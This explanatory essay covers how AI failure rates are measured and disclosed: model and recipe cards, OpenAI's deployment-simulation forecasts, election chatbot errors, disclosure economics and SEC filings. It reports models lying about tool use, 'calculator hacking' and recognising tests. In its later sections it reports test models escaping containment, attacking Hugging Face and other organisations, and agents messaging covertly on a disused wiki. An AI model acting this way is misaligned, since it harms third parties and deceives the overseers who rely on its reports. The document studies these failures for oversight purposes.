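Google also states in its model card that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". The statement gives neither the results nor the thresholds. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that outside readers should be able to trace a safety claim back to the behaviour the developer measured, and forward to its safeguards and the remaining risk. Readers can begin to do this with the sandbox figure, but not with the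 statement about launch thresholds.

The choice of comparison can also make a model look better than it is. thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### What surveys of disclosure have found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores were lower for information about training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release, the last of which is the most relevant to failure rates. But the index also introduced new criteria in 2025 and scored some companies for the first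 time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall may overstate or understate how much any one company's openness changed.

Developers also differ in which tests they report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. It counted more than ten tests related to biological and chemical weapons for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic could therefore look worse than DeepSeek just because it published more.

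Some models were released without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in 2025, although it had promised governments that it would disclose its models' limitations, and Fortune (2025) reported in April that the card was still missing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists that model. A newer problem is that some cards refer readers to another model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the known limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

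Rao and colleagues' AI Model Risk Catalog (2025) compares about 3,000 mentions of risk from model cards with recorded incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in incident databases. Part of this mismatch may come from the databases, since a deepfake scam is more likely to make the news than a slightly biased classifier. Even so, a risk's absence from a card is weak evidence that the risk is small.

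In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) looked for one particular omission in the model cards of *fine-tuned* language models, meaning models trained further for a specific task. They took the 100 most downloaded such models on the sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026 and a random 200 of the next 4,900. Four had no card, which left 296.

About 65% of the cards in the random sample list the main training settings, and 56% give the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Evaluation scores appear in 73%, but only three cards (1.5%) report results from more than one training run. None of the 296 cards states how often training fails.

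The zero-failure bound also applies here. None of the 198 randomly chosen cards contained such a statement, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the cards they represent contain one.

### Why a good average can hide frequent failures

The omission matters because people often repeat the training instead of using the published model. A hospital might apply a published method to its own patients' records, or a company might retrain its model every month as new data arrive. The outcome varies from run to run, and some runs produce a model that does no better than guessing. Choi and colleagues call the set-up, including the starting model, data, software and settings, a *recipe*. The score on a model card comes from one run of the recipe. Two of the cards they examined say this run was the best of three.

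To find out how often training recipes fail, researchers trained models to detect hallucinated answers to questions. They tested 36 recipes, each combining one of nine starting models with one of four amounts of training data, and ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. A run failed if the resulting model's accuracy was below 70%; guessing would score 50%. The researchers considered a recipe acceptable if no more than one run in ten failed.

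In one recipe, based on the RoBERTa-large model, most runs reached about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed. The average was 88.4%, well above the 70% bar, but almost no run scored near that average. If the 47 successful runs all scored 97%, the 12 failures must have averaged about 55%, barely better than guessing.

An average score can stay above a 70% threshold even when most runs fail. If a successful run scores 97% and a failed one 50%, the average drops below 70% only when more than 57% of runs fail. Averaging more runs makes the estimate of the average more precise, but the average isn't what the user needs to know.

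A rule that approved every recipe with an average above 70% would have approved 27 of the 36, and 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. Using the median instead would have approved the same number of bad recipes. Both rules would also have approved 27 recipes from only five runs, too few to show that failures are rare.

Choi and colleagues propose adding a *recipe card* to the model card. The recipe card's author decides in advance what counts as a failure, how many failures are acceptable and how many runs to make. They then report every run, including those a developer would normally discard, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The recipe passes only if that bound is within the acceptable limit.

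One real entry is for a recipe based on a model called BERT-base. The recipe had no failures in 59 runs, so its zero-failure bound is 3.8% at the 90% confidence that Choi and colleagues use, or about 5% at 95% confidence. It passes because both bounds are below 10%. Another recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs, or about 5%. It doesn't pass, because its true failure rate could be as high as 11%.

| Rule for approving a recipe | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of those, failed in more than 10% of runs |
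|---|---|---|---|
| Average score is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| No more than 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The strict rule rejects some good recipes. A recipe that fails in 5% of runs has only about a four in ten chance of passing 59 runs. Supporting a failure limit of 10% takes at least 22 runs without a failure, and supporting a limit of 1% takes at least 459. This is practical for small models. The 59 runs took under seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the much larger Qwen3-14B. Nobody will train a model like GPT-6 Astra 59 times, so the proposal suits the many smaller models that companies adapt from existing ones.

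A recipe card also applies only to the training data used. When Choi and colleagues used the BERT-base recipe to train for detecting hallucinations in dialogue, it failed in 20 of 29 runs, compared with none of 59 on the original task. A hospital that uses a published recipe to train on its own records would need its own recipe card. The party running the training also writes the card, and an outsider can't confirm that it counted every run.

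### One attempt or several

Repetition also matters when the model doesn't change, because the same chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) measures this with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

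The drop in score when consistency is required means that errors are spread over more questions than a single try reveals. If a model always failed on the same few questions and never on the others, its score would not drop. By comparison, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time.

Which figure is more useful depends on the task. A passenger who asks the railway's chatbot one question cares about the chance that the answer is wrong, so the single-try score is closer to what she needs. A company that wants an agent to process the same form thousands of times needs to know whether the agent will keep getting it right. Neither figure measures how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

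### The developers' case

Developers use difficult tests to find weaknesses before release and to see whether a new model still has them. Ordinary prompts are inefficient for both purposes. Suppose two models fail on 0.2% and 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Detecting this difference four times out of five takes about 23,500 prompts per model. If the same models fail on 40% and 20% of a set of difficult prompts, about 80 per model are enough.

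A developer that uses such tests will publish high failure rates, and readers who mistake them for everyday rates will think its product is worse than it is. OpenAI warns about this in several parts of the Astra card, including the section on teenagers. It revised the card in September to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

This argument justifies using difficult prompts, but not omitting the number of trials or changing the comparison model between measures. Reporting that a model failed in 3 of 400 difficult conversations is no more misleading than reporting a rate of 0.75%, and it lets readers calculate the uncertainty.

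Developers can also fairly object that disclosing failures makes a careful company look worse. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and found that some had attacked real machines belonging to three companies during hacking exercises. The models could not tell these machines apart from the fictional network. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and that the earliest attack went unnoticed for about five months. Few other developers publish how many runs they have checked, and one that had never checked could truthfully have reported that it knew of no such attacks.

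## Failure rates measured on samples of real use

A developer can estimate how often its product fails in everyday use by checking a random sample of production traffic. Difficult prompts can instead show whether a new model still has an old weakness.

Suppose the railway picks 5,000 of its 100,000 refund questions at random and finds that the chatbot answered 10 of them wrongly, or 0.2%. The railway knows the exposure because it chose the sample size, and the count doesn't depend on passengers noticing or reporting errors. The 95% range for sampling error is about 0.1% to 0.4%, and checking more answers would narrow it.

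The sample may still leave out part of the traffic, and next year's passengers may ask different questions. Whoever grades the answers will also make mistakes, which can hide part of an improvement. Suppose the grader misses one wrong answer in five and wrongly flags one correct answer in a thousand. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the grader will report about 0.26%. If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate to 0.1%, the grader will report about 0.18%, a fall of only 31%.

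### Simulating a release before it happens

A developer can normally sample a model's real use only after releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for OpenAI to estimate failure rates earlier. The unreleased model replies to random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with each conversation up to that point as context. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of failure, and the share that fail is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model.

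The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The researchers made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but later improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day.

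Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to identify tests, correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every conventional test. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

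### Difficult prompts compared with real rates

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the difficult-prompt tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These tests cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Across the three changes of model, the real failure rate in one of these categories rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of these cases (54%), and the simulation in 12 (92%).

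Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts for that topic, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But being unable to register a change is a real weakness in a test, and the simulation got all three cases right. When smaller changes are included, the difficult prompts were right in 16 of 27 cases and the simulation in 20.

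The difficult prompts are an even poorer guide to how common a failure is. The results for GPT-5.1 show how much the gap varies:

| Failure | Share of difficult prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | About 1,300 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | About 420 |
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | About 420 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | About 125 |

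The model did slightly worse on the self-harm prompts than on those about sexual content, but in real use it produced prohibited sexual content almost ten times as often as prohibited self-harm content. Test and real-use rates differ partly because most real conversations have nothing to do with either subject, and the rest of the difference comes from OpenAI's choice of hard cases for the test. No single factor would convert test rates to real-use rates for all four categories, which is another reason to doubt self-harm estimates that apply test results to ordinary conversations.

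Williams and colleagues also tried fitting a separate conversion for each category, using the three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were still closer to the real rate than the conversion's in six of the nine categories. The conversion failed most clearly on help with non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt. The conversion predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4.

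The simulation's overall advantage in this comparison was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers had also corrected an error in the converted estimates after seeing the real rates, so they do not present the result as confirmation.

### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91. The researchers calculated it on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is 2 or 200 per 100,000. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

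The correlation is high in large part because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts and the real rates is about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of failures they later found. The simulation did better than the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results do not support the researchers' main hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

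The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | "No change" forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

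The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which a developer would want to know before a release. But it lost the overall comparison because of its poor forecast for fabricated facts. Without that category, its average would have been better than that of the "no change" forecast. The registered data had also listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This copying error made the "no change" forecast look worse, and correcting it changed the overall result from a narrow win for the simulation to a narrow loss.

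The worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own real conversations. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed it. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

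Simulation can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before that model's release. This is only one example, however, and the failure was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind was rarer than about 3 in 100,000, assuming their search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times.

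The same grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so these comparisons don't test the grader. OpenAI had validated it for earlier system cards, but a consistent mistake would affect both sets of rates equally. The figure of 322 per 100,000 is also not GPT-5.4's rate of factual errors, because a reply counts as containing fabricated facts only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. Wrong refund advice from the railway's chatbot would not count without that indication.

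### What one product's failure rate leaves out

The study's rates apply to only part of people's use of these models. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's own staff. They also left out the coding agent Codex and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

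If the railway built its chatbot on GPT-5.4 through the API, none of its conversations would be in the sample. OpenAI's figures could be accurate for ChatGPT and still be a poor guide to the railway's failure rate.

Excluding traffic can also distort the overall failure rate a developer measures. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of a model's use and failed five times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 2.6 times the measured one. The study gives no reason to think excluded conversations fail this much more often, but its data cannot rule this out.

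Failure rates also change while a model stays in service. For the median category, the rate varied more between weeks of the same release than between releases, but the categories that varied most changed more between releases. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's instructions while these models were in service, so changes in what users asked may not be the main cause of the weekly variation. The real rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks, beginning a week after its release.

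The simulation also checks only one reply at a time. A chatbot might encourage a user's delusions over hundreds of messages without any single reply seeming serious enough to flag. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve.

Rare failures are the hardest to measure this way. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. A product that handles a billion conversations a week would still have about 100 such failures in that time.

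Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where a rare failure is most likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total, and occurs once in every 100,000 of those. A sample of 500,000 chemistry conversations would contain about five cases, and the developer would divide the rate in that sample by 100 to get the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are likely to contain the failure, and it would miss failures that arise from a new feature nobody has used yet.

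### Simulating the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool responses. A judge model shown a real and a simulated piece of work mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have this extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

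OpenAI later used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own staff's coding tasks. The body of Astra's system card gives the counts missing from the overview. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags were independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test, but when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. OpenAI warns that its employees use the agent differently from outside customers, so the results are mainly evidence about risks inside the company.

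### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot repeat these studies because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats.

The OpenAI researchers took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The failure rates in these replies differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

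Estimates based on public conversations that were two to three years old were off by 2.44-fold on average. That is surprisingly accurate for data of that age, but too imprecise for many decisions. If the estimate is 20 failures per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 8 or 49. Some errors are much larger. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five models and found that 95% of the estimates were within about 11-fold of the real rate.

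WildChat contains few tasks like those people now give to agents. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Errors were much larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll put these errors at about 37 times those for other failures, but the exact figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all eight dishonesty-related categories, which include these six.

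Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public dataset allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Another automated safety test had covered 11 of these models, and the two rankings were almost identical. However, an OpenAI model was judging its competitors, and only OpenAI's models have had their WildChat results checked against real traffic. Anthropic and Google would have to test whether the method works as well for Claude or Gemini.

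### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

Outsiders without access to real conversations can also write realistic questions and put them to AI products directly. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good did this before the US midterm elections of November 2026. By late October, its project had analysed 151,872 English and Spanish answers from seven AI products about 63 races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

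NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

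These rates apply to the testers' questions, not to a random sample of what voters ask. The 13.9% also depends on the mix of products tested. If most voters who consult a chatbot use ChatGPT, the share of wrong answers they see might be closer to 10%.

Another test, in May, shows how much the choice of questions and graders can matter. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. In the October test, only 5.1% of answers to all types of election question contained a clear factual error. Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader and tested Grok, which had the most errors and was not in the October test. The products may also have improved between May and October, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

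Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had done part of its testing through the API, where some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the website and found them similar.

The objection is plausible because companies often build election safeguards into the product rather than the model. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a banner in Claude that directs voters to an official-information service, and web searches that Claude runs for current information. A model without a search tool could easily give last year's deadline. But Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how well these safeguards work, so their account can't show that Claude's website would have done better.

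The nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence, but its strength depends on how many questions it included. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the API and 25% of the time on the website, a comparison with 200 separate questions on each would miss the difference more often than it found it. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day, and publishing both error rates, would do much to settle the dispute.

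A measured failure rate also depends on the dates of the test, because products can change while it is running. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local election officials. ChatGPT's error rate for October may therefore combine answers from before and after a substantial improvement.

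Companies and researchers had the same argument in 2024, when a test of five models found frequent errors in their answers about elections. Meta told CBS News that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its consumer chatbot directed users to official sources in most of its answers to the same questions. AlgorithmWatch, which has also studied chatbots' answers about elections, agrees that tests run through an API can't be fully realistic and wants companies to give researchers better access.

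Proof News' 2024 report *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledges this limit but argues that its results still matter, because other companies build apps and websites on these interfaces and voters may use the underlying models without knowing it. If a local newspaper built a voting guide on Claude through the API, its readers might not get the banner or the web searches. The API error rate could be more relevant to them than the error rate on Claude's own website.

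## What developers gain or lose by recording a failure

A developer could settle a dispute like the one over Claude's election answers by measuring the error rate on real conversations and publishing it, but few rules require this. Most of what outsiders learn about AI failures depends on whether a company looks for them, records them and publishes the results, and the company can lose something at each step.

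### Why silence should count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies may reveal bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose five firms sell refund chatbots to railways, with failure rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%. The railways know the five rates but not which firm has which.

If nobody publishes, the railways assume that every firm has the average rate, 0.3%, so the two firms with the lowest rates gain by publishing. Once they do, the railways assume that the other three have their average rate, 0.4%. The firm with 0.3% now gains by publishing too, and then so does the firm with 0.4%. The railways can then infer that the one firm that hasn't published has a rate of 0.5%.

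This result holds only if published figures are true and cost nothing to publish, every firm knows its own rate, and the railways know that each firm knows this.

Robert Verrecchia (1983) examined what happens when disclosure harms the firm that makes it. Suppose lawyers' fees, bad press and lost secrets harm a firm that publishes as much as a failure rate 0.12 percentage points higher would. The firm with a 0.1% rate still publishes, and then so does the firm with 0.2%. But the firm with 0.3% would lower its apparent rate by only 0.1 points, from 0.4%, by publishing, so it stays silent along with the two worst firms, and the railways can't tell the three apart.

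Ronald Dye (1985) considered outsiders who can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose 20 of 100 AI developers have had a serious failure, and half of all developers have checked their logs. Of those 50, 40 find nothing and say so, while 10 find a failure and keep quiet. The other 50 have nothing to report because they haven't checked, but 10 of them have also had a failure. So 20 of the 60 silent developers, or 33%, have had a failure, compared with 20% of all developers. If only one in ten had checked, the figure for silent developers would be 22%, and silence would be almost no evidence of a failure.

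A developer that suspects a problem may do better by not looking, because if it finds a failure, it has to either publish it or hide it.

Customers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Jin, Luca and Martin, reports a laboratory experiment in which people who received no information guessed that the hidden news was better than it was. That makes silence more profitable than the theory predicts.

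Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that AI companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) describes lawsuits as a likely result of the growing number of statements about AI in annual reports. Disclosure can also benefit companies. One study of share prices found that investors reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

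### What hospitals learned about high counts

A company may also avoid recording failures because a long list looks bad, though research on hospitals suggests that a long list can be a sign of a careful organization. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses thought highly of their managers and colleagues recorded more errors, not fewer as Edmondson had expected, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

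Eight units are too few to settle the question, but *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found a similar pattern in English hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates also scored better on safety culture in staff surveys. They did not have lower death rates, so the study shows that staff felt able to report but does not show that patients were safer.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) used almost six million English reports to look for a link between hospitals' reporting rates and their safety. Hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims per bed, but reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction. The paper advises against using the rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

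A high count is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and the same caution applies to AI developers.

About 70% of the English reports described events that did no harm, and less than 1% described severe harm or death. A reporting system that accepted only reports of severe harm or death would have missed almost all of these events. Most of the AI reporting laws apply mainly to events that severe.

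### What companies tell their investors

US securities law gives companies a stronger reason to disclose. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Investors can sue over misleading statements.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They merged the three press-based databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. For 1,901 of these, a company that provided or deployed the system filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks named in the filings into the same 24 types, and the researchers checked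 whether each incident's type appeared in the filings.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Risk type appeared in the company's filings |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
| Social harms, such as disinformation and damage to news media | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

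A match shows only that the company named a type of risk, often in a general sentence about AI. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In a separate study, Chincholikar and Chawla identified 4 of 307 incidents in filings, a similarly low 1.3%.

Even the 67% for system failures is weaker evidence of specific disclosure than it seems. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 54% of system failures still matched a risk the company had already disclosed, compared with 62% without shuffling. Much of the coverage therefore comes from companies listing many kinds of AI risk. For social harms, 29% matched with shuffling and 1% without it, so chance can't explain why companies leave those out.

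This is probably because companies must disclose what matters to investors. A lawsuit over a faulty driver-assistance system costs Tesla money, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Few people can sue over damage to public debate. The size of an incident also matters, because one misleading image in Google's search results is unlikely to affect Alphabet's share price. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they can't rule out that some companies omitted material risks.

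Companies' disclosure of AI risks has grown quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that companies have become more open about failures, because they seldom said more about a risk after an incident. When a company had disclosed the risk both before and after, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and reworded it without adding anything about the risk in another 44%.

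Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, more companies included such warnings whatever their exposure, so a warning became a weaker predictor of a breach.

The filings also leave out some of the most important developers. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

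*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as major outages or errors that require compensating many customers. This could bring more individual failures into filings, but only those that matter to investors.

### One incident and the records it left

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The two companies' disclosures show how such an event reaches the public record.

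| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed or disclosed |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test have reached the open internet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also compromised accounts on other platforms |
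| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and two outside groups publish their own assessment |

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, published first. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who wrote to OpenAI about the case, Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. If it had not, the public might have learned of the break-in much later or not at all.

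OpenAI's first account was brief, and outsiders pressed it for more. Fortune (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its statement. The August report was much more detailed. Metz and Stone of Bloomberg describe its timeline, including the signs in May, and OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Most of this evidence existed only inside OpenAI, and the two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, could assess the models' behaviour because the company worked with them.

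The incident also shows that press-based counts can count one event several times. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for it: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July 2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (28 July 2026), and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (23 August 2026). The third also covers Anthropic and Meta. The monitor keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and these entries are further apart than that.

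### What others found when they looked back

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own models' attacks on three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest attack to April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. The evidence was already in Anthropic's logs, and the review found it in two days.

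This review is unusual because it reports the total number of test runs as well as the number of failures. The problem appeared in six of the 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. Four of the six involved the same test and the same organisation, so it is safer to count three independent events. That gives a rate of about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 6. This rate applies only to tests in which a model could have reached the internet and lacked the safeguards that customers' models have. The count could be too low if the search missed cases.

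According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Outside researchers then discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on a disused German wiki for two months, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

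A chart of these cases by publication date would show a sudden rise between July and September, although several of the events happened in the spring. Part of the rise came from companies and researchers looking harder for such cases after the first disclosure.

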